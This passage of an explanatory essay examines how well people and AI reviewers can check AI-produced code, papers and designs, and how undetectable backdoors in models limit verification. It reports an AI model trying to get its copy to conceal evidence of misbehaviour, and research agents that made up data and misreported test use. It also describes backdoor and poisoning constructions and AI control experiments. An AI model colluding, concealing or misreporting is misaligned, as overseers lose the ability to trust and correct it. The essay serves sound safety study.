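The completely wrong report recommended replacing curl's correct method with one that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

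Stenberg points out that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever run into, and he often considers such problems less important. That is reasonable for a harmless oddity in an ordinary program, but not for the flaws that matter most to security, since users had not run into Heartbleed or Juniper's altered Q either.

### Why memory errors are the easy case

Developers can build a program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it uses memory it shouldn't. Suppose an AI reviewer suspects that a video player writes past the end of a block of memory. The reviewer can make a file that should trigger the error and open it in the player. If the sanitizer stops the program, the reviewer was right, and anyone can reproduce the error by opening the same file. If nothing happens, the reviewer can drop the idea and try another. A model can make thousands of wrong guesses this way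 without wasting a person's time.

A logic flaw has no such signal. Suppose an accounting program lets any logged-in employee open any invoice. A test can show that Alice can open Bob's invoice, but not whether she should be able to. This may be intended in a small firm where everyone shares the accounts, but it may be a serious breach in a hospital. Somebody has to know what the owners wanted, which often isn't stated in the code.

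About two thirds of the catalogued vulnerabilities that Anthropic names on its dashboard are memory errors. This is partly because many of the projects it chose are written in C or C++, where such errors are common. But even in C, many vulnerabilities are of other kinds. Stenberg reports that curl's developers confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to November, and that a language that prevents memory errors would probably have avoided only 14 of them.

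Even when maintainers can reproduce a crash, they still have to judge whether an attacker could gain anything from it. OSS Scanner sent curl a way to reproduce each problem, but the maintainers decided that most of the reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

### NOVA and the flaws that don't crash

A search by the security company Palo Alto Networks suggests that AI reviewers can also find logic flaws in large numbers. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, by the company's research team, Unit 42, describes NOVA, a system in which several AI models read a project's code, propose vulnerabilities and write attacks to demonstrate them. Other parts of the system then repeat each attack in a clean environment. Unit 42 reports that NOVA found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects in two months, and that only 85 of those vulnerabilities matched anything in public records.

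Just 8 percent of the findings were memory errors, calculation errors or ways to exhaust a program's resources, the kinds of flaw fuzzers are suited to finding. The others included missing permission checks and ways to reach files outside a permitted folder.

The 8 percent is less striking given that only 39 of the 3,915 projects were in C or C++. Most were in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, which prevent most memory errors, so NOVA had few to find. The C and C++ projects are better evidence. They produced 1,925 findings, but only 1,121 findings across all projects were of the kinds that suit fuzzers, so at least 804 of the C and C++ findings, or 42 percent, were of other kinds.

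Outsiders can't check any of this. As Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* points out, Unit 42 has not named an affected project, given a catalogue number or said when it reported the flaws to maintainers. The company also sells protection against newly discovered vulnerabilities, so reporting many of them helps its business.

NOVA's confirmation method is weakest for logic flaws, its most interesting findings. Repeating an attack shows that the program does what the report describes, but the system still has to judge whether the program's developers would object. Curl's maintainers decided that 40 of 45 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. If maintainers rejected NOVA's findings at the same rate, only about 1,600 would be accepted, though many of the projects are very different from curl. Nobody can say whether the true figure is closer to 1,600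 or 14,000 until maintainers publish their verdicts.

### How much do AI reviewers miss?

All these rates describe only the reports that the models made. A reviewer that correctly reported one flaw in a million-line program, and reported nothing else, would have a 100% rate of true findings even if it had missed hundreds of other flaws.

A benchmark of known flaws can directly measure how many a model misses. Anthropic says that on CyberGym, an academic benchmark, models went from finding under 20 percent of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. A model reviewing unfamiliar code could still miss more than 15 percent, because CyberGym's main task gives the model a description of the flaw and asks for an input that triggers it, while a reviewer of new code doesn't know whether there is a flaw.

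An AI reviewer may miss most of the flaws that a later model finds in the same software. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 found about 27 at most. If most of the 271 were already present in Firefox 148, and Mozilla searched as hard both times, Opus 4.6 missed around nine in ten of the flaws that the two models found between them. The result is impressive for Mythos Preview, since developers and fuzzers had also been searching Firefox for years. But it would have been a serious mistake to conclude from the first search that Firefox was secure, and a later model may also find many flaws that Mythos Preview missed.

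Mythos also missed flaws in curl. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities. At most one came from the Mythos scan, so people using other tools found at least 17. The security firm AISLE alone found six. The comparison is a little unfair to Mythos, because many people searched curl over several weeks and may have reported some of the flaws before the scan.

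Unit 42 also tested several models on the same 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 confirmed vulnerabilities, including 185 that no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that the others missed.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much both models missed, by a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and release them. If a third of a second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake. The same reasoning works for flaws:

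1. The least productive model found 139 flaws, and the other model can have found at most 46 of them, because 93 were unique.
2. The most productive model therefore found at most 46/139, or 33 percent, of the flaws in that sample.
3. If it found the same share of all flaws, its 235 findings were at most 33 percent of the total, which makes the total at least 710.
4. Together the two models found about 328, or less than half.

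The estimate assumes that when one model finds a flaw, the other is neither more nor less likely to find it. The true total is lower if the models specialise in different kinds of flaw, and higher if, as seems likely, some flaws are hard for every model. Either way, a clean result from one model would be weak evidence that these projects were safe.

### Do different programs and models fail together?

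Unit 42 concludes that a search needs several models because each finds flaws that the others miss. But reviewers whose findings differ widely can still all miss some of the same flaws, and comparing their findings won't reveal those.

In the best-known experiment on shared mistakes, published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program, a simplified launch control for an antimissile system. The students worked separately but from the same specification. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs.

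Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 130 times. That happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Some students had made the same mistake in their reasoning. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs, so having different authors doesn't help much when the problem itself makes some inputs hard to handle.

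The experiment used one small task and student programmers, so the factor of ten can't be assumed to apply elsewhere. It does show that people working in complete isolation can still fail on the same cases.

AI models have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on much of the same text and often with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree 33 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

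*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. When one model graded others' answers, it tended to favour models that made mistakes like its own. A company that uses a second model to review the first one's work might therefore get a less independent check as both models improve.

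These results seem to conflict with Unit 42's, where the models' findings overlapped little, but the tasks are different. On a multiple-choice test, every model reads every question, so a shared mistake reflects an error in both models' knowledge. In a large program, a model can miss a flaw simply because it never looked closely at that file. Unit 42 found that models agreed more on small packages, where there is less to overlook, than on large applications.

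Running the same model again could therefore also turn up new flaws. Anthropic's OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, which would have been pointless if each run had found the same things. To learn how much of the benefit comes from using different models, researchers would have to compare two models with two runs of one model. More runs can find flaws that a model missed by chance, but not those it would dismiss even if it read the relevant line.

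### When the same model writes and reviews the code

A model can catch its own mistakes. CriticGPT found errors in ChatGPT's code, even though both started from the same trained model. In the Bun translation, one instance of Claude caught a memory error that another had written.

This works because reviewing is a different task from writing. Most of the models that Li and colleagues questioned could name a defence that none of their programs included. A reviewer with the same knowledge might well notice the omission if asked to list the missing defences. As in the Bun project, the reviewer should also not see the writer's explanation, because a plausible one could lead it to the same wrong conclusion.

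Self-review works less well when the model's error comes from a false assumption. A model that treats every fourth year as a leap year will approve its own work that uses that rule. A different model would catch the error only if it used the correct rule, and the 2025 studies suggest that this is less likely than people might expect from the number of competing models. An outside source, such as the official calendar rule or a person who knows the subject, would help more.

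Deliberate flaws are a harder test for an AI reviewer. In AI control experiments, which test ways of using models that might be working against their users, AI reviewers caught many but not all of the backdoors inserted into code.

If the writer and the reviewer are the same model, they may also both be trying to get the flaw through. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Even without contact, a model may be good at predicting what its copy will overlook. A company that uses one model for both jobs would then have its weakest review when the writer can't be trusted. Using another company's model as the reviewer makes cooperation less likely. So does using a weaker model that people have more reason to trust, although it will probably understand less of the code.

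## Are analyses, research papers and designs harder to check than code?

Analyses, research papers and designs are usually harder to check than code. A developer can test a program on a new input within seconds, but research papers, which AI systems now also write, can't be tested this way. A paper's conclusion may depend on a choice of data or method that looks reasonable on the page, and the error may appear only when somebody repeats the work. A design may fail only after years of use. When researchers inserted major errors into medical papers, reviewers found less than a third of them on average.

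### Referees and planted errors

Scientific journals check manuscripts by peer review, in which a few experts read each one and advise the editor. In a study published in 1998, Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a medical journal, and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who responded found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16 percent found none. Hiding the authors' names from some reviewers did not improve their reviews.

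In a larger experiment, Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008). Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often found biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that favours one group. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper had identified this error, compared with under 40 percent of the others.

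After the first paper, some of the reviewers attended a workshop or worked through a training package. According to ASAPbio, which promotes open peer review in biology, both groups then found significantly more major errors than untrained reviewers, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools four trials of training, mentoring and feedback with 616 reviewers and finds no effect on the quality of their reports, though the margin of error is wide.

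These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed, since a referee who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest. But journals seldom use more than two or three referees. If three referees work independently and each finds 2.58 of the nine errors on average, all three can be expected to miss at least 36 percent of the errors, or just over three. They will miss more if some errors are harder to find than others, as the results for biased randomisation suggest.

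### A spreadsheet that readers couldn't see

Referees usually see only the manuscript, which doesn't reveal every error. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90 percent of national income had shrunk by 0.1 percent a year on average since 1946. Politicians in several countries cited the paper in arguments for cutting public spending. The paper appeared in a conference issue of the *American Economic Review*, without the journal's usual refereeing. A referee would probably have missed its errors anyway, because the published averages did not show how Reinhart and Rogoff had calculated them.

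In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result for a class and couldn't. They sent him their working spreadsheet, and he saw that a formula meant to cover 20 countries covered only 15. He and two of his teachers also objected to missing data and to the way Reinhart and Rogoff had combined the countries.

| Correction (each added to those above it) | Average growth with debt above 90% |
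|---|---|
| None, as published | −0.1% |
| The formula covers all 20 countries | 0.3% |
| Australia, Canada and New Zealand get their missing years back | 1.9% |
| Every year counts equally, instead of every country | 2.2% |

The famous formula explains only a small part of the difference. The missing years mattered much more, mainly because the spreadsheet included just one of New Zealand's five high-debt years, 1951, when the country's economy shrank by nearly 8 percent. That year counted as much as Britain's 19 high-debt years combined.

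Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong. They denied selectively leaving out data, defended giving each country equal weight, and pointed out that growth was still lower above 90 percent than below it. Anyone with the spreadsheet could quickly confirm the formula error, but recalculating can't settle the disagreement over weighting, which is about what the average should represent.

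### AI referees

The American Economic Association, which publishes that journal, and other societies have arranged to add reports from an AI tool, Refine.ink, to their submission process. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested Refine.ink and other systems on ten psychology papers with ten planted errors each. Refine.ink found 57 of the 100 errors. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71, and the worst found 30.

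All the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so in this test the benefit came from using different models. Litvak notes that settings that make a model's answers vary more might have changed the result.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and excluded data, along with the details of the plan they had registered in advance. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the one that worked. Litvak's first set of errors, made before he began deleting text, had been so easy that the models found nearly all of them.

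Litvak didn't check all the planted errors by hand or measure false alarms, though GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did estimate false alarms. They inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical. The table gives some of the results for astrophysics.

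| Reviewer | Citation errors found | Numerical errors found | Mathematical errors found | General errors found | All errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence instruction | 9% | 42% | 19% | 44% | 29% |

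The two Claude Code reviewers used the same model and tools. The one given detailed instructions wrote short programs to recalculate the papers' numbers, while the one given a single sentence asking for a referee report just read each paper and replied.

Citation errors were the hardest to find because the evidence is in a different paper. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, even with the detailed instructions. Skepthical has to read them, which gave it an advantage, but not in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better.

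For most of the systems, fewer than 10 percent of comments on the unaltered papers were clearly wrong. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Among those made by the leading models, 30 percent were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. Other AI models made most of these judgements, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper.

Other kinds of error, such as errors of logic, may be harder to catch. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error of logic in a finding, result or conclusion. The best AI reviewer caught 27 percent. The systems in that test ran on different models, so the low score may reflect weaker reviewers as much as harder errors. In some cases, the reviewer flagged the error in its notes but left it out of its report.

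None of these experiments gave people and AI systems the same manuscripts. GPT-5.5's 71 percent and the 29 percent that BMJ reviewers found in their first paper came from different papers with different errors, so comparing them doesn't show that AI referees are better than people.

### What a finished paper leaves out

Suppose a researcher tries 20 methods on the same 1,000 test questions, and each method would be right 70 percent of the time in the long run. If their scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7 percent on average, by chance alone. The researcher publishes only that method and its score. Anyone who reruns the published program on the same questions gets the same score, so recomputing confirms the result. On new questions, the method would score about 70 percent, and a record of the other 19 attempts would have shown why.

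AI systems that do research can make this mistake automatically. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which run experiments and write papers about them. They took five attempts at a project and swapped their test scores so that the attempt with the best training results had the worst test score. Both systems tended to choose attempts with high test scores even when the other results were poor.

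The researchers also looked for cheating by randomly changing 30 percent of the answers in a test set, so an honest method should get no more than about 70 percent right. Agent Laboratory reported 71 percent in one run. It had used only part of the test set and didn't say so in its paper, though it hadn't looked at the test answers during training. In another run, it made up data to save time and again didn't disclose this.

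Some of Agent Laboratory's other choices were arbitrary. When it had to pick from a list of 20 test sets, it took the first four in 82 percent of the runs where it made a choice, regardless of how the list was ordered. A referee who saw four suitable test sets in the finished paper would have no reason to object.

Luo and colleagues then had an AI auditor judge whether projects contained faults like these. It was right 51 percent of the time, about the same as chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74 percent when it also had the system's logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives later figures of 54 and 81.5 percent from the same team. The cases included faults that the researchers had induced, and both systems used models that are now old, so the study doesn't show how common such faults are in current AI research. The gap between the two audits is more likely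 to last, because even a better auditor can't read what the paper leaves out.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also cites a 2025 evaluation by Beel and colleagues that found more basic faults. Of 12 automated experiments, 5 failed to run properly, and 4 of the 7 resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, which recomputing would expose.

### Two projects that the original authors rejected

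AI-written papers have passed peer review at conferences, but that is weak evidence of quality. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter check. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors, who had worked on the same questions for months, then graded the results as if they were NeurIPS submissions. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

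The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and wrote a script that reproduced every result. Their helper agents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of faked results in the finished papers. The problem was in the papers' conclusions. One question was how to detect when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was built for. The agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". Rerunning the script would have confirmed every number in the paper without revealing this problem.

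An AI reviewer with access only to the finished paper did notice the flaw, objecting that the failure of six hand-designed measures didn't prove that nothing would work. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance. But they listed the most serious faults among many small ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Zubeldia and colleagues found that the same tool caught 41 percent of the errors planted in astrophysics papers.

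We can't tell from this how good the AI reviewers were, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. The human graders knew that AI agents had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar weaknesses, but two research questions are far too few to estimate how often agents fail. The study does show that a thorough check can require people who have already spent months on the question.

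### When the experts' answers are wrong

A mathematics problem with a single definite answer looks much easier to check, because a computer can compare two answers instantly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built the FrontierMath benchmark from such problems, which expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. In an earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems and used 10 percent as a cautious estimate of the error rate.

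Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the corrected version, released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42 percent of the original 350 in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Errors in FrontierMath's answer key could go unnoticed because they cause correct answers to be marked wrong, and people expect models to fail on a benchmark designed to be extremely hard. The faulty tests that OpenAI found in coding benchmarks also failed correct solutions, but an engineer can read a test and run it against a working program. Checking a FrontierMath answer requires solving the problem again. AI reviewers helped by doing enough of that work to show people where to look.

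### The Pentium's missing table entries

Chip designers can simulate a chip before they make it, so in principle they can test a design as programmers test code. They also have more reason to test than programmers do, because they can't replace a faulty circuit with an update once customers have the chip.

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, calculated quotients in steps, using a lookup table. Five table entries contained 0 instead of 2. Most divisions never used those entries, but the ones that did could give wrong answers. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. Intel estimated that one random division in 9 billion would go wrong. By the 3/N rule, testers would need about 27 billion random divisions for a 95 percent chance of hitting the flaw.

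Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, came across the Pentium's division flaw in 1994 while adding up the reciprocals of huge numbers of primes. His results on a Pentium didn't match those from an older computer. He spent months ruling out other causes, then told colleagues that October. Intel had already found the flaw but had not told the public. It first offered to replace chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division, then dropped that condition and set aside $475 million for replacements.

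Any of these errors is easy to expose by multiplying the quotient by the divisor. But few people would check every division this way, and Nicely noticed the problem only because he was doing an enormous number of divisions and comparing the results from two machines.

Chip makers then turned to formal proof, which covers every pair of numbers. In the mid-1990s, AMD had the division method of its K5 processor proved correct with a machine-checked proof. Intel built its own verification teams, and in 2009 its engineers reported that proof had replaced much of the usual testing for the part of the Core i7 that does the calculating. Division suits formal proof because its specification is short. The result must be the exact quotient, rounded in a stated way. No one can specify a safe bridge or an effective drug so briefly.

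### Running, recomputing, replicating and waiting

How soon an error can come to light depends on the kind of output.

| Output | Most useful check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A program or a chip's arithmetic | Running it, or a proof if the specification is short | Rare inputs; a wrong specification |
| A calculation from existing data | Recomputing it from the original data and code | A poor choice of data or method |
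| A general claim about the world | Replication with new data | A bias that both studies share |
| A design meant to last for years | Long use | Failures that take longer than the trial |

Work that seems to need one kind of check often needs another as well. Reinhart and Rogoff calculated an average growth rate for heavily indebted countries, and politicians used it as a claim about how debt affects growth. Recomputing the average could correct it, but replicating the claim would require new data from heavily indebted countries, which might take decades to accumulate.

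AI can speed up the first two kinds of check considerably, since an agent can rerun a program or recalculate a table in minutes. It can also quickly run new experiments that take place entirely on a computer, but it can't speed up the physical processes that other experiments depend on, such as patients recovering or metal corroding.

Suppose an AI system designs a pump seal that should last 20 years, and engineers run 3,000 of the seals for a year without a failure. By the 3/N rule, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 will fail in the first year. But seals made of a material that turns brittle in its eighth year would pass the same trial, even if engineers tested 30,000 of them. Engineers can age the seals faster with heat or pressure, but that exposes only the kinds of wear that heat and pressure accelerate.

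## Would limiting AI to checkable tasks keep hidden flaws from doing serious harm?

Limiting AI to work that people can check would probably stop many hidden flaws from doing harm, but not the most dangerous ones. People can often recognise a good result or confirm a reported mistake. Showing that a piece of work contains no serious flaw is much harder, especially if its author may have hidden one. Companies would therefore also need ways to contain the damage from flaws that checkers miss, and competition gives them a reason to neglect both the limit and the containment.

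Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, defended a version of the proposal in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wanted AI systems to do most of the research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), while people judged the results and discarded anything they couldn't rigorously evaluate. Such a limit keeps people safe only if four premises hold:

1. People can check enough valuable work.
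2. Their checks catch most serious flaws.
3. The flaws they miss do limited harm.
4. People keep to the limit even when competitors don't.

### Is checking easier than making?

Some work is far easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished one, as *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a more extreme example: finding two 1,000-digit primes from their product. This is practically impossible, but checking an answer takes a split second. Even an unreliable AI system would be useful for such tasks, because people could throw away its wrong answers with almost no effort.

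*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* also gives a less convincing example: a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly check that it works. A quick check can show that photos appear, but not that strangers can't read private messages.

Leike thinks evaluation is easier than generation in most fields, including sport, consumer products and ordinary jobs, where managers judge employees in much less time than the work takes. He also cites the NeurIPS conference, where two committees agreed on 77 percent of their decisions even though, by his estimate, reviewing a paper takes about 12 hours in total and writing one takes more than 1,000. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have agreed 62.5 percent of the time. Two committees can also agree on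 a paper because both missed the same error.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, similarly argues that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to think of one, and that confirming a physics theory is easier than inventing it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replies that people get this impression from tasks they chose because the results were easy to check. In his view, reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, he says, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answers that under the same penalty for making an error, nobody would be competent to write papers either.

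In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that he and Christiano mainly disagree about whether checking something is easy, not just easier than making it. Suppose a secure program takes a person 1,000 hours to write and 500 hours to check. Checking is easier than writing, but it still takes a lot of work. If an AI system writes the program in an hour, nearly all the remaining work is checking, and a company in a hurry can save 500 hours by skipping it.

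### Finding one flaw and showing there is none

Sudoku and factoring belong to a class of problems called NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems have no quick method of finding a solution, though nobody has proved it. Leike cites this belief to support his view, but it concerns only NP problems, so it doesn't show that most useful work is quick to check.

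In software security, a claim that a program has a flaw can be much easier to check than a claim that it has none. Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number as input. One number that makes it leak a password proves the program is flawed, and anyone can confirm this quickly. Showing by testing that no such number exists would require trying every possible input, which is as impractical as searching at random for a saboteur's 64-bit trigger. A formal proof might avoid this, but only for a property that somebody has stated correctly.

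Wentworth's own example is a program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. A more practical example is the product of two large primes. Anyone can multiply the primes, but no one knows a quick way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors.

Christiano answers that checkers can send back work when they can't tell whether it is correct. The person who multiplied the primes can hand them over, and a programmer can write a program that obviously stops. This is a good reply, and it makes the proposal stricter, since people would accept only work that comes with evidence they can follow, such as a formal proof. But it does not help when work looks obviously correct and isn't. The OpenBSD flaw survived for decades because it depended on a condition that looked impossible.

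Christiano would use a second AI system to find such flaws. Leike makes the same suggestion in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, because people can judge a reported bug much more easily than they can find one. Christiano looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that even laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out. Wentworth objected that if some tricks were too subtle to recognise even when pointed out, people would rarely learn about them, so a lack of examples proves little. Christiano replied that in software, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can settle the question by attacking the program.

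The 2026 searches partly support Christiano. Security firms confirmed most of the findings they reviewed from Anthropic's models, and judging each one was surely quicker than finding it by hand. But the firms couldn't keep up with the number of findings. Curl's maintainers also decided that most of the reports they received did not describe vulnerabilities, and they could not have settled that with an attack alone.

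Developers can fix every confirmed flaw an AI reviewer reports and still not know how many remain or when to stop looking, as Mozilla's two searches of Firefox showed. The fixes improve the software, but they may not be enough for a developer who needs assurance that an untrusted system left nothing dangerous behind.

### Could people check a decisive plan?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people can't check the most important AI outputs. His *AGI Ruin* discusses "pivotal" acts, which are actions large enough to stop anyone from building an AI system that would destroy humanity. He claims that if an AI output is powerful enough to achieve this, people can't establish that it is safe to use by checking it.

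Yudkowsky argues that because people can't already carry out such an act, an AI system's plan for one must depend on something the system has worked out and they haven't. People therefore wouldn't know enough to foresee everything the plan would do. A system whose plans they could fully foresee would be weaker than they are in that field. He compares people looking at such a plan to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the complete design of an air conditioner and still can't tell why cold air would come out.

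However, that person could stand in front of a working air conditioner and feel the cold air. People can often check a result without understanding how it came about. But they couldn't learn this way whether the machine does harm somewhere else. Around 1930, chemists introduced CFCs as coolants because the chemicals passed tests for toxicity and fire. Researchers didn't realise until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Yudkowsky's argument is strong for plans whose effects spread through the world like this.

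Yudkowsky's argument is weaker for outputs such as mathematical proofs. People can use Lean to check a proof that none of them could have found, because its correctness doesn't depend on what happens in the world afterwards. He also hasn't shown that a series of smaller, checkable results could never add up to something decisive. Leike hopes for roughly this from AI systems doing alignment research. But as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out, some parts of that research seem easier to evaluate than others, and the easier parts may not be enough.

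People can check plenty of commercially valuable work well enough to use it. No one yet knows whether they can check enough to protect themselves from dangerous AI systems.

### A backdoor that nobody can detect

Leike accepts that work designed to deceive its checkers may be much harder to evaluate. In his example, a malicious AI system writes the code for training another model and secretly controls the random numbers the code uses. That can put a backdoor in the trained model, and an evaluator who doesn't know the trick will miss it.

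*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical basis for this danger. It considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. A dishonest company could deliver a different classifier from the one an honest company would, and keep a secret key. With the key, it can take any application and find a very similar one for which the classifier gives the opposite decision. The company could then charge applicants for telling them which digits of the loan amount to change.

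The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *g* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of the theorem:

- An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that people who can only run it can't find even one input on which the original and the altered version differ. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
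- For two simple kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that stays undetectable even if people have the training data and every number inside the network. This assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve.

If the assumptions hold, neither better testing nor a more capable AI reviewer will help, unless the reviewer can solve those problems. The classifier would do well on the bank's accuracy tests, because one that did noticeably worse would be detectable.

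The theorem is about trained models, not ordinary programs or research papers, and it doesn't show that today's large models contain such backdoors. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that the version for people who can see the whole network covers only networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than current systems. It also notes that the 2022 work didn't analyse how much power the key adds. In one of the two constructions, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the person who has it.

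Bogdanov and colleagues then prove a stronger theorem for some deep networks. The first layer must compress the input at random and stay fixed during training, and the remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a different one for which the network gives almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find pairs of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

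Even unlimited computing power would give a detector little advantage here. If the first layer compresses the input a hundredfold, the statistical distance between honest and backdoored networks is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Someone given either one with equal probability could identify it correctly at most about 55 percent of the time. But current language models don't have this design.

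Defenders are better placed against a cruder attack, which poisons a model by adding training examples that teach it to misbehave when it sees a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender can reconstruct the attacker's rule for recognising triggers if the rule enters training only through the labels on those examples. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and can then learn the rule through the same training that taught it to the model. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

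This is only partly reassuring, because a defender who has never seen a trigger has no examples to learn from. The result also doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker plants through the random numbers, as in the 2022 theorem, or by editing the network directly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how this could work for some models by comparing it to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

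They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers on a scale that wraps around, like a clock. Suppose the scale has 100 positions and an attacker has made the program give a wrong answer for 7 + 5. A cautious user never asks for 7 + 5. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for three other results:

1. 7 + 60 = 67.
2. 5 − 60 = −55, which is 45 on this scale.
3. 67 + 45 = 112, which is 12 on this scale.

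The random numbers cancel out, and the user gets the right answer without knowing where the program is wrong. If the program fails on a random 15 percent of its inputs, all three results are right about 61 percent of the time (0.85 cubed). If the user repeated the procedure 101 times with new random numbers each time, the most common answer would be right about 99 percent of the time.

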